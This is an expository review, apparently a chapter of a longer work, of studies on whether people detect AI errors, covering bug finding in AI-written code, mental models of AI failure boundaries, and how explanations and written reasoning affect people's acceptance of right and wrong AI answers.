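Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function (a reusable piece of code) that returns the largest number in a list, and it writes this in the programming language Python:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for i in range(1, len(numbers) - 1):
        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]
    return best
```

The function takes the first number as the largest so far, then goes through the others and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so three numbers have positions 0, 1 and 2. Python's "range" stops just before its second value, so the "- 1" makes the loop skip the last number.

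A reader who says that this function finds the largest number in a list has stated its purpose correctly. To find the bug, she has to trace the code, working through it line by line with actual values. With the list 3, 5, 8, the best number starts as 3. The loop runs once, for position 1, and 5 replaces 3. The function then returns 5 without comparing it with 8.

Tracing the function on the list 3, 8, 5 gives 8, which is correct. The bug changes the result only when the largest number comes last, so with ten different numbers in random order, the function is right nine times out of ten. Someone who traces a list that gives the right answer may still notice that the loop skipped the last number, but someone who only checks the answer will not.

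Some comprehension tests bring a reader closer to finding a bug than others. "Explain in plain English" questions ask for the purpose of a piece of code, and *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) contrasts them with tracing. Other tests ask people to predict the code's output. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) also describes studies that measure comprehension by having people find and correct defects, so in those studies comprehension includes bug finding by definition.

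Restating code also differs from restating prose. A patient who accurately restates the screening reply repeats its mistake, but a programmer who states the purpose of the function above leaves the mistake out, because she is describing what the function is meant to do.

### Reading the code one expects

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. In each task, the student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read code from Code Llama, an old language model, and predicted what that code would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the code had bugs. The researchers counted a description or a piece of code as understood only if the student got all three predictions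 right.

| | Understood the code | Did not understand the code |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the description (95 tasks) | 40 (42%) | 55 (58%) |
| Did not understand the description (65 tasks) | 12 (18%) | 53 (82%) |
| All tasks (160) | 52 (32.5%) | 108 (67.5%) |

These counts give a correlation of about 0.25 between understanding the description and understanding the code. Knowing what the code was for helped, but most students who knew this still failed to work out what the code did.

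The students failed more often when the code had bugs. One function was supposed to reverse the spelling of each word in a list and then sort the list, but a buggy version reversed the words again after sorting. For "cat" and "dog", the function should return "god" and "tac", but the buggy version returns "dog" and "cat". A student who assumes that the code works will answer "god" and "tac" for both the description and the code. Of the 32 students, 29 made this kind of mistake at least once, giving the same output for both when the code returned something else.

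Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to assume that an automated system is right, because they had reminded the students that the code might have bugs. That may be part of the explanation, but they did not test whether students trust code written by people less. Many of the students also lacked the knowledge to trace the code, and 18 said it used Python features they did not know. A student who has never seen the notation for reversing a word can do little but guess that the code does what the description says.

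The result complicates measuring comprehension first and bug detection second. A student who knows that the function should return "god" and "tac", and predicts that the code will return "dog" and "cat", has enough information to see that the code is wrong. If she predicts that the code will return "god" and "tac", she has missed the bug, and her answer counts as a failure of comprehension. The two scores would correlate largely because they measure the same thing.

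Researchers could avoid the overlap by testing comprehension on inputs that the bug does not affect, such as 3, 8, 5 in the earlier example, or by testing it on a correct version of the code before planting the bug. Asking only what the function is for also avoids the overlap, but a student can then get full marks from the function's name without reading the loop.

### Sensing a bug and locating it

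A reader can sense that code is wrong without being able to locate the error. Half of the students in Zi and colleagues' study (16) described moments when code seemed wrong but they could not predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description, while the other six knew only that there was a bug. One student noticed a mismatch but blamed the example in the task description.

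The ten people who found the error had failed the comprehension test on the same code, which casts doubt on the test as a measure of who can find bugs. Predicting an output requires getting every step right, but a person may be able to find a bug by understanding only one step.

MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Logic Errors*, gave a similar task to 964 students in an introductory C programming course. The students read three short functions, one of which returned the largest number in a list. Each function was either correct or contained one of three planted bugs. The students described what they thought each function was for and then listed any errors.

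When the code was correct, 93% of answers reported no error. When it had a bug, only 34.5% identified it, with rates between 28% and 46% across the nine buggy versions. Students seemed able to tell whether code worked but not what was wrong with it.

However, the published counts don't support that reading. MacNeil and colleagues counted a blank answer as "no error", and 483 of the 700 answers they scored for correct code were blank. Of the 217 answers that weren't blank, 166 (76%) were correct. A student who skipped every question would have scored 100% on correct code and zero on buggy code. For buggy code, they counted both blank answers and wrong guesses about the bug as failures, so the results don't show how many students sensed a problem they couldn't locate.

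MacNeil and colleagues do not report whether students who understood a function's purpose found more bugs, although the students' descriptions of each function could have shown this.

They also gave the code to two language models that are now outdated. GPT-3 found 87% of the planted bugs and GPT-4 found 99%, far more than the students did. But GPT-3 also reported problems in 21% of its reviews of correct code, and GPT-4 in 58%. Many of the problems GPT-4 reported were about things like missing comments.

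Students do much better when they know a program has failed. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues had 917 students in another introductory C course ask an AI system for code. When the code was correct, their software usually replaced it with a version with a small bug, such as a loop that started one position outside the list. The students could run the code and see a test it had failed.

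Students edited the code themselves in 68% of cases where the first version they received had a planted bug. Of those edits, 92% led to working code before the student asked the AI for another version. The median change was four characters.

The difference between 34.5% and 92% doesn't measure how much a failed test helps, because the tasks differed, the students could run their code repeatedly, and those who chose to edit may have already seen the problem. But a failed test does show the reader that something is wrong, and it often suggests where to look. Someone who learns that the input 3, 5, 8 returned 5 will probably check what happened to the last number.

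Earlier research also found that bugs are harder to find than to fix. For *Debugging*, Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues (2008) interviewed 21 students at seven colleges. The students found 70% of the bugs and could generally fix the ones they found. Incorrect loop conditions were among the hardest to find. Students in *Debugging From the Student Perspective* also said that finding bugs was harder than fixing them.

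### Code people wrote, generated or had never seen

Researchers can change how well people know a piece of code by having them write it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig did this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers varied which program went with which condition.

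Once the two programs had passed their tests, the researchers planted four bugs in each. They planted five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Some bugs shifted a number by one, while others reversed a condition or swapped a plus for a minus. Participants learned that they would have to look for bugs only after they had finished programming.

| Code | Planted bugs found | Markings that were wrong | Average search time |
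|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2.4% (3 of 127) | 2 min 3 s |
| Generated with the chatbot | 80% | 3.4% (4 of 116) | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% (17 of 134) | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found the most bugs in the code they had written, and few of the places they marked in it were false alarms, so they were not just more suspicious of code they knew. Differences in prior knowledge probably don't explain the result either, because the same people worked under all three conditions.

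It is less clear whether comprehension made the difference, because Oertel and colleagues measured comprehension by bug finding and did not test it separately. Memory certainly helped. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the bugs they found in their own programs, compared with 34% in the generated ones. A programmer who remembers typing a plus can spot a minus without working out what the code does. Someone reading a new AI explanation has no earlier, correct version to remember, so they are most like the participants who read unfamiliar code.

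The experiment also tested whether people accurately judged their own understanding. Before looking for bugs, 33 participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the two programs they had produced. These ratings avoid the overlap in Zi and colleagues' test because the programs had passed their tests and did not yet contain the planted bugs.

Each extra point was associated with about 20% less search time per bug found (p = 0.041), though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 35%. Still, people's feeling of understanding seems to have been more useful here than in Glenberg and colleagues' experiment with contradictory texts. The participants had built the programs and seen them pass tests, so they had more evidence for judging their understanding than a reader who has just finished a paragraph.

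However, 41 of the 66 ratings were the maximum of 5, and 18 of the 33 participants gave both programs the same rating, so the ratings could not distinguish many cases. Participants' ratings of their general coding skill predicted time per bug more strongly, with each additional point associated with about 34% less time. Because time per bug combines speed with the number of bugs found, it does not show that people who felt they understood the code missed fewer bugs.

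How participants used the chatbot may also have affected how quickly they found bugs. In an exploratory analysis, those who kept more of its code unchanged, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each bug. Ten participants said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One explained that the tests had passed and left any problem to "my future self".

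### Good programmers who debug poorly

Most students learn to trace code before they can explain its purpose, and to explain it before they can write their own. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (Sarsa, Denny and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Murphy and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the ability to explain code in plain English and the ability to write it. Debugging may improve along with these skills.

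Understanding code often doesn't mean being able to find its bugs. In a 2005 study, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues found that many students who programmed well were poor at debugging. *Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* (2024) takes this to mean that debugging skill commonly lags behind programming skill. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found, in a study of 21 students, that most good debuggers were good programmers but some good programmers debugged poorly.

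Programming skill is not the same as understanding a particular program, so this doesn't necessarily mean that comprehension helps little in detecting errors. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly write in *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* that the good programmers who debugged poorly in Ahmadzadeh's study did not understand the structure of the program they were debugging. The students blamed this on someone else having written it. Programmers who debug AI-written code are also working on code they didn't write.

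Whalley and colleagues conclude that effective debugging requires a good method as well as comprehension. They watched three students debug aloud and found that a lack of precision or sustained effort held them back. In reviewing earlier studies, they name tracing as one of the most effective tactics and describe students who changed code because it "didn't look right". Some of those students removed correct code. But this approach can work when a bug follows a familiar pattern, which is one reason to doubt that comprehension is always necessary.

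Software companies have faced the same question since the 1970s, when IBM introduced formal inspections in which engineers read code to find defects. *The Role of Comprehension in Object-Oriented Code Inspections* (Dunsmore, 1999) quotes the view that "you cannot inspect what you cannot understand". Many inspectors use checklists that direct them to particular features of the code. Dunsmore was concerned that inspectors who read only those parts can miss how one part depends on another. *The role of comprehension in software inspection* (Dunsmore et al., 2000) reports two experiments that found a relationship between comprehension and inspection but could not establish its precise nature.

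In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar program with and without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. Copilot improved their results but not their comprehension (p = 0.59), and the students whose results improved most did not reliably understand more. Students with better comprehension did inspect and revise the code more often, but this study, too, leaves open which led to which. They may have checked more because they understood enough to see what needed checking, or they may have come to understand the program by checking it.

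## Does an accurate mental model of an AI system help people notice its mistakes?

Knowing how an AI system works does not reliably help people notice its mistakes. In one set of experiments, people who could see how a simple system calculated its answers were better at predicting those answers, but slightly worse at correcting a large error. Knowing when the system fails is more useful, and a person can know that without knowing how it works.

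### How a system works and when it fails

A mental model of an AI system can include knowledge of how the system works and of when it fails. A radiologist using the system described earlier, which finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, might learn that it responds to a label one hospital prints on its films, or that it often misreads films from portable machines.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people's knowledge of a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), defines a person's model of this boundary as a function, m: x → {T, F}. It gives T if the person trusts the system to get input x right and F if she does not, and it does not describe how the system works.

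Suppose the system reads 100 films, 20 of them from portable machines, and gets exactly those 20 wrong. A radiologist who knows this can reject its answer on every portable film. Her hit rate is then 100% and her false alarm rate is zero, even if she doesn't know why the system fails on them. If the system gets only 10 of the 20 wrong, she still catches every error this way, but she also rejects 10 of the 90 correct answers (11%).

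Bansal and colleagues call this inconsistency stochasticity. They also varied parsimony, which is how simple the boundary is to describe, and dimensionality, which is how many features each case has. All three affected people's mental models and how well people and the AI performed together. People learned when a system fails more easily if its boundary was simple and consistent. Extra features make learning harder because they multiply the possible patterns. With three yes-or-no features, there are 6 possible one-feature rules for when a system fails and 12 two-feature rules, while with ten features there are 20 and 180.

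Anthis and colleagues tested whether people struggle more with an AI system that fails where a person would succeed. They showed participants ten of the system's attempts to draw diagrams, with all its errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the system on a new diagram and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant.

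Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on whether a pattern of failure fits their expectations and on how clearly they can see it. Both patterns in the experiment were easy to see. People readily rely on calculators, even though a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's. They know what it can and cannot do, although few could explain its circuits. But the bids measured how much people would rely on the system, not whether they could tell which diagrams it would get wrong.

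A mental model of when a system fails can also go out of date, which is the main subject of the companion paper. Suppose an update fixes all 20 errors on portable films but introduces 5 on other films. The system now makes fewer errors, but a radiologist who still checks only portable films catches none of them.

### Seeing how a price is calculated

The clearest evidence that predicting a system and catching its errors can come apart is about apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, who estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. A statistical model helped them. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in the main comparisons, the same prediction. The researchers varied only whether the model used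 two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see the calculation. The two-fact model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The very last, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the model predicted

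3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms because its price per bathroom doesn't depend on the number of bedrooms.

People who could see the two-fact calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see either calculation stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The gap, calculated from the published statistics, was small, at about $37,000 or a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect appeared again, at about a third of a standard deviation, when 750 new participants saw prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country. On the two-bathroom apartment, which had a less odd layout, seeing the calculation made no significant difference to how far people moved from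 the model's price.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact model's calculation followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its calculation hidden. Those who saw the eight-fact model's calculation strayed furthest from the model's prices, which made their own estimates worse.

In the experiment, a participant can predict the model's price accurately and still fail to correct its mistakes. She guesses what price the model will give for an apartment and separately estimates what the apartment sold for. She predicts the model well if her guess is close to the model's price. She corrects its mistake if her own estimate is far from the model's price when that price is badly wrong. To do this, she needs to base her estimate on something other than the model. If she has learned the formula so well that she uses it to price apartments herself, her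 estimate always equals the model's price, and she accepts every error.

In a pilot study, participants estimated the price of each new apartment before they saw the model's price. Those who had seen the two-fact calculation gave estimates closer to the model's price than other participants did. Some of them had probably begun to count $350,000 per bathroom, much as the trainee teachers in the physics video experiment began to use the false idea of stored force to answer questions.

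Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the calculation did harm. One is information overload, since people who are busy with a formula may overlook a strange layout. The other is anchoring, in which a number already in view influences a person's estimate. In the first two experiments, participants estimated the price while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could see the calculation had correctly guessed that the model would predict a very high price. The others had guessed too low, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would take the strange layout into account, but their lower guess was a more sensible starting point for their own estimate.

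Two further experiments tested these explanations. In one, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the model's calculation then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the other, 800 people used the two-fact model without having to guess its predictions, so such guesses could not anchor them. Seeing the calculation still made people worse at correcting the prices of unusual apartments, which means anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation.

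Half of the participants in the last experiment also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In that group, seeing the calculation no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for information overload. The result fits that explanation, but a formula with three numbers is not much information, and the message would have helped anyone who had overlooked the layout, whatever the reason. Seeing the calculation may also have made the price look justified.

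One strong argument for showing people the calculation is that it helped the researchers find a case where the system would fail. They invented the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much the formula adds for each bathroom, and they point out that such a case would have been harder to find without the formula. But they were looking for a failure, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments.

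### Predicting an AI system without knowing its rule

Participants were doing forward simulation when they guessed the model's prices. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to measure how much inaccurate explanations damage people's understanding of a system. Their results also show some of the test's limits.

The 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. Each line rose and fell at random, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added in one short stretch. Coloured shading showed which stretch the AI had supposedly used. Participants needed the shading because each line had other peaks and valleys of similar size. They also had to look at the line itself, because the shading did not reveal the class. They practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted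 its answers for 20 more without feedback.

For one group, the shading covered exactly the correct stretch. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the explanations | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
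| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a drop of 15 percentage points to a rise of 2. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

These averages combine the scores of people who worked out how to predict the AI and people who did not. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right. Someone guessing would do that about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others scored near 50%. With explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

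Of the 23 people who predicted so well, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend in the line, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned to match the shape under the shading to a class but been unable to explain how, or had a false idea of how the AI worked. The link was stronger in the other direction, since 12 of the 14 people who described the right rule also predicted well.

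Knowing the rule helps a person catch errors because she can work out where it will fail. Suppose the lines came from a heart monitor and a loose wire added a sharp peak. Someone who knows the AI looks for a single peak could foresee the mistake, but someone who believes it follows the overall trend could not, even if she had predicted its last 20 answers correctly.

People's own ratings were a poor guide to who understood the AI. With fully correct explanations, people who rated the explanations more highly tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but with less accurate explanations, most of these correlations were close to zero. The share of people who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with fully correct explanations, and still 40% with 70% correct explanations and 37% with 55% correct explanations.

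The experiment by Baer and colleagues shows that a faulty explanation can leave people with a poor mental model and a feeling of understanding. It does not show how often people would have caught an error, because the simulated AI never made a mistake and the researchers did not ask participants whether the shading was wrong. It also cannot separate knowledge of the AI from knowledge of the task, because a participant who learned the AI's rule had also learned the correct way to sort the lines. The difference between the two kinds of knowledge mattered in the apartment experiments, where the model's rule was sometimes badly wrong.

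### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can also get a false picture of a system from an explanation that contains no errors. The 200 participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* saw accurate explanations of models that predicted people's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw four kinds of explanation:

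- a chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall (feature importance)
- a map of how one person's prediction changes with two of the measurements (decision surface)
- the smallest change that would alter one person's prediction (counterfactual)
- the complete model, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. The importance chart, for example, shows whether glucose matters most, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

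| Explanation | Correct on what it settled | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Complete model | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression results.)

Someone choosing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. For three of the four explanations, participants did worse than that on questions the explanation left open, so they were drawing conclusions it did not support rather than just guessing. On average, they answered "cannot infer" to about 1.9 of eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. Counting "cannot infer" as an objection gives a hit rate of about 28%, a false alarm rate of about 19%, and a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.3.

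The two explanations that people understood best were also the two they most often over-interpreted. But the evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only the counterfactual explanations differed significantly from the others in how well people recognised what was left open. People found the complete model hard to understand, yet they over-interpreted it nearly as often as the easier explanations. Participants who understood more of what the explanations settled were also not significantly better or worse at recognising what was left open (p = 0.10). The pattern therefore concerns kinds of explanation, and gives little evidence about whether people who understand an explanation well are more careful than people who understand it poorly.

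When an explanation settled whether a statement was true, people who judged the statement correctly were more confident than people who got it wrong. But when the explanation left the question open, people who wrongly drew a conclusion tended to be more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't. This second difference was significant for feature importance and the complete model.

Some of the same researchers later interviewed nine people to find out how they reach such conclusions (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026, *Explanation Navigator*). The participants saw explanations of an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation listed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. One participant saw that three facts had lowered it and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". That does not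 follow, because if having many loans lowered the score, taking out more would hardly help. Another explanation used curves to show how the score would change if one fact changed. All nine participants used the shape or size of the curves to rank the facts by importance, although the curves do not show importance.

In a larger online experiment with 316 people, those who had only the explanation recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about the list and 16.4% of those about the curves. The rates were 65.7% and 60.6% for participants who had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not answer their question and then offered one that could. These participants also got more of the answerable questions right, so they had not just learned to say "cannot tell".

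A person who has drawn such a conclusion won't discover her mistake by checking the explanation for errors, because everything in it is true. She is worse off in this respect than the patient with the screening reply, who could find the false 99% in the text.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can read it that way in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025).

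The researchers had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, solve 15 school maths problems. To find out which sentences in the reasoning influenced a later one, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. They then gave 80 people, all with degrees, 50 multiple-choice questions that asked which of four sentences would change a later sentence if removed. As a hint, participants saw how the changed sentence would begin.

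Across 4,000 answers, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%. A technical education did not help, and neither did spending longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning begins by restating these facts and later includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the restatement did not change the later sentence, even though a reader would naturally connect the two. Presumably the model could still take the figure from the problem itself. The later sentence depended instead on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the reasoning continued with what to find first.

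People did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen3 (20.9%). The Qwen3 result is below chance, which suggests that people's ordinary sense of what follows from what sometimes misled them.

However, a sentence can change the order of a model's steps without changing its final answer, so these results may exaggerate how badly people misread the reasoning that matters. They also do not show that people would miss mistakes in that reasoning. Both models solved all 15 problems correctly, and a reader can check that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which sentence led to which. On problems like these, someone with a very poor mental model of the system could still catch a wrong answer. The misreading matters more to someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, such as a teacher who suspects it copied a hint instead of working through the problem.

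### What a useful mental model would contain

Being able to predict a system should help a person catch its errors when she can find the right answer on her own. An estate agent who knew the apartment formula could compare its prices with what she knows about the market, and might soon notice how it prices bathrooms. A newcomer who learned about prices from the formula would have nothing to compare it with. This would explain why knowing the formula helped the researchers find the model's weakness but did not help their participants.

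To help a person catch errors, a mental model should include the conditions under which the system fails, described so that she can recognise them in a particular case. "The model adds $350,000 per bathroom" is accurate, but she has to work out when that becomes a problem. "The model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms" is easier to use. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such statements behaviour descriptions, meaning details of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Knowing how large or frequent the errors are also helps. For the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two-fact model predicted $1,190,000, and the apartment had sold for $649,000.

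People also need to know what an explanation leaves out. Otherwise, they may fill the gaps with false beliefs about the system and use those beliefs to decide when to trust it.

All this is much harder with a general-purpose language model than with a formula for apartment prices. People ask it about almost anything, its errors do not follow a simple rule, and a new version may fail in different places. Knowing that it produces text by predicting one word after another would not help the patient in the screening example decide which of its four statements to doubt. It would help her more to know that AI systems sometimes ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a test result. She would then know what to check, but she would still have to do the calculation.

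## Do clear explanations make people accept wrong AI answers?

A clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing or make the mistake easier to see. In several experiments, people who saw an explanation accepted more of an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong. In others, people who saw one caught more errors, especially when it made the mistake easy to spot.

Hardly anyone has tested clarity directly by giving people a clear and a clumsy version of the same false explanation. Most researchers compare an explanation with no explanation, or one kind of explanation with another.

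### Agreement and recovery

An explanation can affect how people treat the AI's right answers, its wrong answers or both, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates. Agreement is the share of right answers that people accept, and recovery is the share of wrong answers that people replace with the right one.

Agreement is 100% minus the false alarm rate. Recovery is stricter than the hit rate because it requires reaching the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one. A patient who rejects the 99% in the screening reply but guesses 50% scores a hit without recovering. In experiments where people can only accept or reject an answer, recovery and the hit rate are the same.

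Together, the two rates determine how often people end up with the right answer:

accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × agreement) + (share that are wrong × recovery)

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time. Adding explanations raises the share of its correct answers that people accept from 80% to 95%, but lowers the share of its errors that they correct from 50% to 10%. Overall accuracy rises from 77% to 86.5%, so a company that measured only accuracy would consider the explanations a success, even though people now correct only a fifth as many errors.

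### When readers cannot check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who had finished high school and chose problems they would struggle to solve. The maths, physics and chemistry questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

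Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the model's answer. The other four groups also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separate explanation of why the answer was right, or a separate explanation with arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement | Recovery | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 0.16 |
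| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with any kind of explanation than with none. Those who read the model's full reasoning did this as well as those who read arguments for and against the answer, but they were more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the model's reasoning and the one-sided explanations were "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

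Only the one-sided explanation lowered recovery, by about 4 percentage points, while arguments for and against raised it by 7. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so both differences could easily be chance. Agreement changed more, rising by about 14 points with either the full reasoning or the one-sided explanation.

There is stronger evidence of misplaced trust in another part of the study. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts:

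| Explanation and rating | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Full reasoning, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| For and against, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| For and against, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When people felt that the full reasoning had helped them understand, they accepted nearly every answer, and their sensitivity was only about 0.2. When they felt it had not helped, their sensitivity was about 0.8. Answers with reasoning that felt helpful were right slightly more often than the others (55% compared with 44%), but people relied on that feeling far more than the difference justified.

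The pattern was the opposite when participants saw arguments for and against the answer. Those who found the arguments helpful had a sensitivity of about 0.7, while those who did not were close to guessing. Perhaps understanding both sides teaches readers about the answer's weaknesses in a way that understanding only the reasoning behind it does not. However, participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

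Teng, Tan and colleagues' *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy in a trial with 111 medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it. According to Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial, the students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main hospital training. They answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

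| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 |

The misleading explanations often combined accurate premises with a false conclusion, as the screening reply does. Among students who saw these explanations, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation supported, compared with 25% among students who saw no explanation. Overall, students chose that option on about 64% of questions with the misleading explanation and 20% without it. For the most persuasive explanations, the figures were 82% and 18%.

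These students could do little to guard against wrong explanations, because a student who doesn't know the medicine cannot tell where a plausible argument goes wrong. They scored 21% without help, about what guessing would give if the questions had five options, as many medical exam questions do. More advanced students might have recovered from the AI's errors more often.

Oddly, though, the students readily followed misleading explanations but gained almost nothing from correct ones. If they had believed whatever they read, correct explanations should have raised their scores sharply. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more explicitly to one option, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much more influence false explanations have than true ones. The explanations were also either entirely correct or entirely wrong, and Teng and colleagues acknowledge that real AI output is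 more mixed.

Students' confidence rose by about the same amount with correct and misleading explanations. Those who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way, much like the trainee teachers who watched the false physics video. Steyvers and colleagues' longer explanations also raised people's confidence without improving their judgement.

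### Right answers with wrong explanations

An explanation can also be false when the answer is right. A reader who accepts both may learn a false reason for the answer, which could cause her to make mistakes when she works alone.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read descriptions of the three styles and classified six photographs. They then classified twelve more, most of them with AI help, and a final six without it. The AI's answers were always right, but for one group its explanations did not match them. For example, it might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but cite features of another style.

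| Help with the twelve photographs | Accuracy with help | Later accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI answer, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI answer, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The AI's answers were always correct, so the middle column gives agreement for the three groups with AI help, and the study could not measure recovery. People agreed with the AI less often when its explanations were wrong than when they were correct (p = 0.021), so wrong explanations probably made some people less willing to accept the answers. But people who saw wrong explanations still accepted 86% of the answers, about the same share as people who saw no explanation.

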